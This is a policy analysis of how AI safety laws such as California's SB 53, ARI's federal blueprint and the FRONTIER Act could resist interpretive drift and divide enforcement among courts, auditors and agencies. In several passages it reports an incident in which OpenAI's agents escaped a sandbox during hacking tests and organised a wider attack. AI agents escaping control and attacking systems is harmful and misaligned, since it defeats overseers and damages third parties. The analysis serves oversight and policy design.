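A safe harbour protects a company from a penalty if it meets stated conditions. This limits the effect of courts extending a rule, because a developer that met the conditions cannot be penalised under a later ruling. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are "substantially equivalent" to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rules, and does, counts as complying with California's reporting duty. Any drift in the federal rules would then carry over to California, although the office must withdraw the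 designation if those rules are no longer equivalent.

Another kind of safe harbour rewards companies for reporting. The Institute for Law and AI suggests one for Europe, modelled on a US aviation programme. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which now receives about 100,000 reports a year. The waiver gives people less reason to interpret a reporting duty narrowly. This approach might work less well for AI developers, which may also keep quiet to protect trade secrets or their reputation. Protection from penalties is also worth much less to OpenAI in California, where the penalties are small, than in Europe, where they are large.

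A safe harbour can lead a company to do only the minimum needed for protection. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, therefore rules out any immunity or safe harbour for developers that comply with its standards. Under the blueprint, however, the government would not penalise a developer solely for a truthful disclosure. The interpretation of a safe harbour can also drift. In 1995 Congress protected many company forecasts from fraud suits if they came with "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts have argued since about which warnings are meaningful.

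### Letting an agency define the term

A legislature can give an agency the power to define a term and to revise the definition as technology changes. For forty years, US federal courts often let agencies do this even when Congress had not expressly told them to. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a judge first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If it had not, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency.

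*Chevron* deference let agencies correct judicial drift. In *National Cable v. Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court held that an agency could replace a court's earlier reading of an ambiguous statute. But agencies could also reverse their own readings. The Federal Communications Commission did so in 2015, 2017 and 2024 on whether broadband is a service it can regulate much like the telephone network, each time after a new president had taken office or changed policy.

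The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats, and lower courts had deferred to the agency's reading of the fisheries law. The Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, especially if it is careful and consistent. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright* to reject the Federal Communications Commission's latest reading of the law on broadband.

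*Loper Bright* still allows express delegation. If Congress validly gives an agency the power to define a term, judges must respect that choice and check that the agency stays within its power. One of the court's examples, which closely resembles an AI reporting duty, requires companies to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". A federal AI law could use the same clause for "critical safety incident". The clause settles who writes the definition, but the definition can still leave much open to dispute, as the nuclear one does by referring to a "major reduction" in public protection.

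*Loper Bright* concerned a federal statute, so state courts need not follow it when they interpret state law. California's Supreme Court explained that state's approach in *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). If the legislature has given an agency power to make regulations, a judge asks only whether the regulation is within that power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. If the agency is merely interpreting the statute, the judge decides how much weight its view deserves. New York courts defer more readily when a term calls for technical expertise. Since 2018, Florida's constitution has forbidden judges to defer to an agency's reading of state law.

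The Institute for Law and AI would let California's Office of Emergency Services add categories of reportable incident by regulation. Under *Yamaha*, courts would have to accept a new category if it met those two conditions. Arnold and Llerena favour a narrow rulemaking power that could also reduce what must be reported, because some events will matter less once people understand them.

An ordinary California regulation requires at least 45 days for public comment, and another state office then has up to 30 working days to review it. Those two steps take about three months, and drafting the regulation and replying to comments add more time. The process is still much faster than most trials, but a new category could easily take effect one model release too late. The agency also needs staff who can tell which new events are dangerous.

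### Guidance in California and Europe

An agency can also publish guidance once a dispute has shown that a term is unclear. Guidance is quick, and it can stop a developer's narrow reading from becoming normal practice because nobody objected. Snow's statement is the closest California has come to such guidance so far. A court would probably give it little weight, because he made it at a hearing and not in a formal, reasoned decision. His office later told Mission Local, correctly, that SB 53 does not make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, but it did not say where the threshold lies.

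California also limits what agencies can do informally. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the state's Supreme Court held a labour agency's written enforcement policy void because the agency had not followed the procedure for making regulations. A court could therefore do the same to a general definition of "materially increased" if the Office of Emergency Services published it and treated it as binding without following that procedure.

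Guidance has more effect in Europe, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on frontier models and says it will follow its own guidelines. The Commission also promises "increased trust" to developers that sign and follow the Code of Practice, as OpenAI has agreed to do. In *Dansk Rørindustri v. Commission* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its guidelines in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A developer therefore has some protection if the Commission suddenly takes a stricter view.

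The Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means. If it held that a "serious incident" requires physical damage, the Commission could not restore the wider reading by reissuing its guidelines, and legislators would have to change the Act. But a court will rule only if someone brings a case. A developer that follows the guidelines gives the Commission no reason to fine it, so the guidelines could remain in force for years without a judge approving them. The Institute for Law and AI wants the AI Office to use this influence to state that an attack by a model counts as a serious incident, and that a near miss does too when it shows a material increase in risk.

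### Appeals and references

An appeal can correct one judge's mistake or settle a disagreement between courts, but only if the losing side chooses to bring one. A developer that wins on a lenient reading has no reason to appeal, and the attorney general who lost may prefer to spend the money on another case. The highest courts also choose most of their cases. The US Supreme Court hears about 60 of the roughly 4,000 cases it is asked to take each year, which helps explain why it took 35 years to interpret "exceeds authorized access".

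In the European Union, national judges can refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice, and courts whose decisions nobody can appeal must generally do so if the answer is unclear. These references weaken the parties' control over which questions reach the top court, although the parties can still settle before the judge asks. An answer takes about 17 months on average. References on the AI Act's frontier rules would come mainly from private lawsuits, because a developer challenging a Commission fine goes directly to the EU's General Court and can then appeal on points of law.

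California has weaker versions. A trial judge can state that a ruling depends on an unsettled question of law, which encourages an appeals court to consider it early. A federal appeals court can ask the California Supreme Court what a state law means. If a suit under SB 53 ended up in federal court, asking the state court could keep federal judges from developing their own reading of the law.

### A specialised court

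Legislators could send every AI safety appeal to one court. That would prevent conflicting appeals rulings within a country and let a few judges learn the technology. Congress did this for patents in 1982, when it created the Federal Circuit because regional appeals courts were treating patents differently.

The new Federal Circuit made patent law more uniform but also more favourable to patent holders. The economists Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner (2004) reported that regional courts had upheld 62% of trial rulings in favour of patent holders over about three decades, whereas the Federal Circuit upheld 90% in its first eight years. It also overturned 28% of rulings against them, up from 12%. The mix of cases may have changed, but the shift is large. The Supreme Court later unanimously rejected several of the Federal Circuit's doctrines, including its approach to injunctions in *eBay v. MercExchange*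 (2006) and its test for whether an invention is obvious in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007).

Even a single court can be inconsistent. R. Polk Wagner and Lee Petherbridge (2004) found that Federal Circuit judges used two methods to interpret patents, and that the result depended partly on which judges heard the case.

An AI safety court would probably have too few cases to keep its judges busy, and the same handful of companies would appear in most of them. Its judges might also reinforce one another's views, which would make large shifts more likely, as linked rulings did in the toy model. A specialised court is therefore better at reducing disagreement between courts than at correcting a shared bias.

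### Overriding a court by statute

A legislature can reverse a court's reading of a statute by passing a new law. This can correct any kind of drift, but only if enough legislators notice it and agree on a replacement. Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge (2014) counted more than 270 Supreme Court readings that Congress overrode between 1967 and 2011, or about six a year. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell sharply after 1998. Richard Hasen (2012), using a narrower definition, found an average of 12 overrides per two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990 and fewer than three from 2001 to 2012. Both counts cover only the Supreme Court, so they leave out some of Congress's responses to lower courts.

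Even a successful override can take years, as it did when Congress took nine to reverse *Sutton*. Judges may also keep using the old decision afterward. Brian Broughman and Deborah Widiss (2017) found that citations to a precedent fall much less after Congress overrides it than after the Supreme Court overrules it. Some of those citations are harmless, since an override may reverse only part of a decision, but the pattern held when they looked only at the part Congress had replaced.

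State legislatures may be quicker. California's legislature could start rewriting SB 53 less than five months after the Hugging Face attack. But it would be responding to a widely reported disaster and an official's public statement. A series of rulings that each moved the threshold slightly would attract much less attention.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law even if nothing dramatic has happened. ARI proposes that its federal scheme end after nine years unless Congress renews it, and that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, review each part before then. Nine years is a long time in AI, since a developer releasing models at OpenAI's recent pace would release about 29 in that period.

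The history of Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act suggests that expiry dates limit drift only when legislators know how courts have read the law. Section 215 let the government obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, a specialised court that meets in secret read this to allow the collection of nearly all Americans' telephone records. Congress renewed the section unchanged in 2010 and 2011, and many members did not know about that reading. Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed it in 2013. A federal appeals court rejected the reading in May 2015, and the section expired on 1 June. Congress restored the section the next day in a law that ended the bulk collection.

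The third deadline worked because the secret had become public. An AI safety law with an expiry date would therefore need courts to publish their rulings, and any auditors who interpret it to publish their reasons. Expiry is also risky, because the whole rule lapses if legislators cannot agree to renew it. Section 215's expanded powers lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew them.

### What regular resets would do

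The toy model, in which each ruling has a 60% chance of raising the reporting threshold, can illustrate what dependable correction could achieve. Suppose a legislature or agency restores the original threshold after every five rulings. The table compares where the threshold stands after 25 rulings, just before the next correction.

| Correction every five rulings | Expected shift | Standard deviation | Largest possible shift |
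|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 9.8 | 50 points |
| Full reset | 2 points | 4.4 | 10 points |
| Each reset undoes half the drift | 4 points | 5.1 | 19 points |

A full reset cuts the expected shift by four-fifths and the standard deviation by more than half. The courts remain just as biased, but the bias has less time to accumulate. Even a partial correction achieves most of this reduction. With few developers and few suits, however, five rulings could take a decade, and changes in technology or company practice could alter the rule's effect much sooner. The timing of a reset would therefore need to depend on elapsed time as well as the number of cases.

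### Correctors can weaken a rule too

The serious objection to all these devices is that whoever can correct a court can also weaken the rule. Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably before any court saw it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, which is largely why the Hugging Face attack was so hard to fit into the act. They dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general would have had the power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers, but they replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

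In the toy model, suppose that each reset leaves the threshold two points higher than the last one because developers win a small concession. After 25 rulings, four resets have added eight points and the latest five rulings are expected to add two. The total is 10 points, the same shift expected without any correction. Regular review therefore protects a rule only if the reviewer's own bias is smaller than the drift it removes.

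Expiry dates are the most open to industry pressure, because opponents can win by blocking a renewal. A fixed review date that leaves the old rule in force would get legislators' attention without giving opponents that advantage.

Agencies are exposed in a different way, because a governor or president usually chooses their leaders and the same few companies supply much of their information. An official can soften informal guidance without a vote or a hearing. Regulations are harder to soften because the agency must publish a proposal, answer comments and defend the result in court.

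Legislators face more lobbying than almost anyone. Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI investors and executives, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. But legislators vote in public, and companies do not always want weaker rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Mission Local, however, it has called for a stronger SB 53 since the Hugging Face attack. A company that already faces lawsuits may prefer a clear duty that also binds its competitors.

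Ordinary appeal courts are harder to influence than legislators or a specialised court, where everyone knows which few appointments matter. But they are also the slowest to correct drift, and they can act only on the cases that reach them.

Drafters can reduce the danger by letting regulators strengthen some rules but not weaken them. The Institute for Law and AI would let California's agency add reportable incidents but does not propose letting it remove any. ARI would stop regulators from removing a category of risk named in the statute or lowering the margin of safety set in the previous cycle. Regulators could still relax a technical requirement if better science made it unnecessary. Someone would then have to judge whether the new margin was as safe as the old one, the kind of open question that precise definitions avoid.

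One-way powers also let duties pile up, as environmental statements did. For incident reports, a reasonable compromise would let an agency add categories by regulation but let only the legislature remove them, so any weakening would require a public vote. A duty to have adequate safeguards is harder to protect this way because nobody can yet list the observable events that would show that a safeguard is adequate.

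## How could enforcement powers be divided among courts, auditors and agencies?

Congress has not yet decided who should enforce safety requirements on frontier developers. Courts or licensed auditors could lead enforcement, or an agency could set the standards and decide who has broken them. Companies could also police themselves with outside review. In a layered design, auditors would find the facts, an agency would interpret the rules and courts would punish violations.

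### Courts lead

If courts were the main enforcers, developers would pay for the harm they cause, and judges would order them to stop conduct that threatened further harm. Supporters such as Gabriel Weil want developers to bear the cost of risks they understand better than any official does. General laws on negligence and nuisance can also cover conduct that no legislator foresaw.

Congress could strengthen this design by making it easier to sue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, one proposed by Sens. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and one by Rep. Lori Trahan, that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.

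Some groups that sue AI developers would rather have a regulator. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards. Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter, and two months later both sued five developers in San Francisco. They seem to be suing because no regulator exists, so their support for this design is weaker than Weil's.

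### Licensed auditors lead

The case for auditors is that they can hire specialists at market salaries and change a test as soon as it stops working. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose the largest private role, in which private regulators would write requirements and collect fines.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government in charge but sees one strong argument for auditors. It thinks the government can keep enough expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously as their number grows. That argument is still mostly about the future, because there are few developers and few auditors today. Under American and European limits on private delegation, a public body would also have to be able to overrule the auditor.

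### An agency sets the standards and decides

ARI published a detailed version of this design in August 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework covering five dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. California already requires something similar, but under ARI's design a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and update them regularly, so a developer could not delete a promise that those standards required.

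ARI separates checking whether a developer follows its framework (*compliance assurance*) from checking whether the framework meets the federal standards (*adequacy assurance*). Private bodies could eventually help with compliance assurance, but only the government could judge adequacy.

At first, government staff would do all the examining. They would test models, and a standing team would inspect each developer's practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. If enough accredited verifiers emerged for a particular danger, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government's examiners. Later, a second verifier, assigned by the government, would take over most of the government's share of the work. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a marked difference between two assessments would trigger a review. The Gujarat experiment supports this arrangement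 because it also combined assigned auditors, central payment and re-checks.

The government could stop a developer's work in two ways. In an emergency, a named senior official could halt training, internal use or a release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Even without an emergency, if a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop until they resolved the dispute.

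Under that second rule, doubt counts against the developer, which is appropriate for a model as hard to assess as Astra. But ARI sets no deadline for resolving such a dispute, so a slow or hostile regulator could keep a safe model off the market by disagreeing.

Standing supervision can also be too lenient. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

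Some members of Congress want a stronger agency. Rep. Pramila Jayapal would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate, and high-risk systems to get federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

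### Companies police themselves

President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and sees the AI industry as critical to global competition, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House Accord follows this approach.

The best argument for a voluntary system is that a developer can act on a suspicion it could never prove to a judge. Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No court or agency had ordered the delay. A voluntary system can also start before Congress passes a law.

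Amodei doesn't want to rely on voluntary action. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments before training and independent evaluators inside each company. The outline also suggests a 60- to 90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published blueprints for federal legislation by the summer. ARI objected then that no proposal required a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. This objection applies less to Amodei's later outline, which includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models.

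Outside review may also become less reliable as models improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. An auditor hired under the accord would face the same difficulty.

### Auditors find facts, an agency interprets and courts punish

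The FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closest to the layered design. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would also need an IVO to assess them continuously.

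A halt would normally go through these steps:

1. An IVO that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days.
3. With a written finding of that risk, the Secretary can issue a final order for up to 90 days, and can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

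The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Setting the penalty by the day settles how to count a continuing violation, which the state laws leave unclear. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. That is only about 6% of Anthropic's daily revenue at its July rate, but a wilful violation would also be a crime.

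The bill would have auditors do more than find facts. An IVO would have to assess whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". An engineer can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but deciding how many medical discoveries would justify a given chance of mass death is a political choice. ARI's rule is better because it leaves judgments of adequacy to the government alone. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

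Anthropic's draft bill has similar layers, with outside evaluators reporting imminent dangers to the Commerce Department, but it requires a court's approval before a model can be halted. The danger must involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. Going to court first protects a developer from an official acting on a grudge, but it also leaves the model running while the judge reviews the evidence.

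### Federal bills since the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

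The revision would also leave stricter state laws in force. The July version would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, so it threatened the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The new version uses *floor preemption*, under which federal law replaces only weaker state rules. Similarly, under ARI's blueprint, following federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective.

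*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that someone must decide which law is more protective. A 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but Illinois's annual private audit is harder to compare with continuous examination by federal staff. If a developer argued that the federal examination replaced the audit, a judge would probably have to rule, so courts would keep some control over how the laws are interpreted even if an agency led enforcement.

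Technology companies would prefer one national rulebook. Their trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the three frontier laws apply to only a few companies.

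Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which he wants Congress to pass before the year ends, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after certain incidents. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not cover that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the company must offer the system to others. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and the main model was unreleased.

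Any strong bill also has to get past the president. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might attract that much support, but expects a bill with strong rules to struggle.

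### *SEC v. Jarkesy* and the right to a jury

Congress may not be able to let an agency fine developers without going to court. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own administrative judge, and ordered a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury trial in federal court.

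The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", the kind of case that English courts of law traditionally heard. The court concluded that the SEC's case was of this kind, mainly because the agency sought a financial penalty to punish and deter, but also because securities fraud closely resembles ordinary fraud. Congress can send some disputes over "public rights", such as customs duties, to an agency without a jury, but the court held that this exception did not cover Jarkesy's case.

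The ruling still allows some agency penalties. In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the court had let an agency penalise employers who broke new workplace safety rules. In *Jarkesy*, the court left that decision standing but read it narrowly, as a case about technical duties unknown to the common law.

Whether a developer could demand a jury trial over an AI penalty could therefore depend on how Congress writes the duty. A fine for misleading the public about a model would resemble the one in *Jarkesy*, while a fine for connecting a test machine to the internet would look more like the one in *Atlas Roofing*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have considered a general duty of care for AI companies. A claim for breaching that duty would resemble negligence, a familiar common-law claim,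 so a developer would have a strong argument for a jury.

The agency-led design is the most vulnerable to a challenge under *Jarkesy*, because ARI wants the government to issue penalties. The regulator could avoid the problem by suing in court, as attorneys general would under the FRONTIER Act. A jury would then decide whether the developer had broken the rule, though under *Tull v. United States* (1987) a judge can still set the penalty. Without a jury, an agency could probably still issue an order to stop using a dangerous model, because such an order prevents harm instead of punishing anyone. The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts or apply to the European Commission's fines.

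### The Hugging Face attack under each design

The table assumes that each design was fully working in July 2026. The agency column follows ARI's blueprint and the layered column follows the July version of the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's staff linked the company's agents to the attack on 20 July, so the first row shows who would learn of OpenAI's role next.

| Question | Courts lead | Licensed auditors lead | Agency leads | Companies police themselves | Layered |
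|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns first, after OpenAI? | The public, on 21 July | The auditor working at OpenAI | Government examiners | OpenAI's hired auditor, if its contract gives access | The IVO, then the Commerce Department |
| Who can order a halt? | A judge, if someone sues | The auditor, unless the agency overrules it | A named senior official | OpenAI's managers | The Commerce Secretary |
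| How soon? | About 1 August, if someone sued on 21 July and the judge took 11 days, as in *Epic v. Apple* | 20 or 21 July | 20 or 21 July | 20 July, if the managers wanted to | About 23 July, if the IVO took its full 72 hours |
| Who decides what the rule meant? | The judge | The auditor, then the agency | The regulator, then a court | OpenAI | The IVO at first, then Commerce, then a court |
| Who can reverse a mistake? | An appeals court | The agency, then a court | A court | OpenAI's managers | Commerce after a hearing, then the courts |

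All these halts would have come after the break-in. Resident auditors or examiners might have acted sooner if they had learned of the irregular activity and the RubyGems attack in May. An order at that point to isolate the hacking tests could have prevented the July attack, but neither a judge nor the public knew enough in May to ask for one.

The Commerce Secretary might also have lacked the power to order a halt on 23 July. The attack probably counted as a "loss of control", which the FRONTIER Act would make reportable. But an emergency order requires a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The Secretary could argue that agents able to organise 700 attackers might soon do far worse. OpenAI would reply that the damage was small and the attack had ended. ARI's regulator could avoid this argument by disputing whether the sandbox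 was adequate, which would stop further tests until the two sides settled it.

### An unsafe system let through or a safe one stopped

Any enforcer can err by letting an unsafe system through or by stopping a safe one. Suppose *p* is the chance that a system is unsafe, *L* is the loss from letting an unsafe system through and *S* is the loss from stopping a safe one. Stopping the system is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *L*).

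The length of a halt therefore matters a lot. In the table, *S* is all of Anthropic's revenue during the halt, at its July rate. This is too high for an order against one model, but it leaves out customers' losses.

| Length of halt | Cost if the system is safe | Chance of danger that justifies it, if an accident costs $1 trillion | The same, if an accident costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (ARI's emergency order) | $0.5 billion | 0.05% | 35% |
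| 45 days (FRONTIER provisional order) | $8 billion | 0.8% | 89% |
| 90 days (FRONTIER final order) | $16 billion | 1.6% | 94% |

An official who believed there was a one-in-1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would be right to order a 72-hour halt but not a 45-day one. ARI's short first order is therefore better suited to an emergency in which nobody yet has good evidence. The court can require stronger evidence before it allows a longer halt. If the potential accident would cost only a billion dollars, even the short halt needs strong evidence, and liability can play a larger role because a large developer could pay for the harm.

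The designs also differ in how often they stop safe systems and how often they miss dangerous ones. Courts would probably stop few safe systems, because the plaintiff normally has to prove its case, but they will miss dangers that nobody can prove in time. ARI's regulator would probably miss fewer dangers but stop more safe systems, because it can halt work during a dispute. The next table applies invented error rates for each design to 100 systems, ten of them unsafe. Stopping one safe system counts as a loss of one unit.

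| Design | Unsafe systems let through | Safe systems stopped | Total cost if letting one unsafe system through costs 1 unit | 5 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies police themselves | 8 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 160 |
| Courts lead | 6 | 1 | **7** | 31 | 121 |
| Licensed auditors lead | 5 | 3 | 8 | 28 | 103 |
| Layered | 3 | 9 | 12 | **24** | 69 |
| Agency leads | 2 | 19 | 21 | 29 | **59** |

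With these numbers, which design has the smallest losses depends on how harmful it is to let an unsafe system through compared with stopping a safe one. Self-policing has the smallest losses only when letting an unsafe system through is less than half as harmful. The court-led design does best when the two errors are equally harmful, auditors when letting an unsafe system through is two to three times as harmful, the layered design when it is five times as harmful, and the agency-led design when it is more than ten times as harmful.

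Much of the disagreement between supporters of these designs may be about that ratio. Trump worries mainly about holding back an industry that competes with China's, while Casar and Sanders worry about a system that nobody can control. People who agree on how often each institution makes mistakes could still prefer different designs.

However, an enforcer's competence can matter more than the ratio. If the agency let through four unsafe systems instead of two, it would make more errors of both kinds than the layered design, and no ratio would justify choosing it. An agency that cannot hire enough engineers could easily perform that badly. ARI's plan to have government staff do all the examining at first is therefore the riskiest part of its blueprint, though ARI has good reason to start that way, given the lack of independent verifiers.
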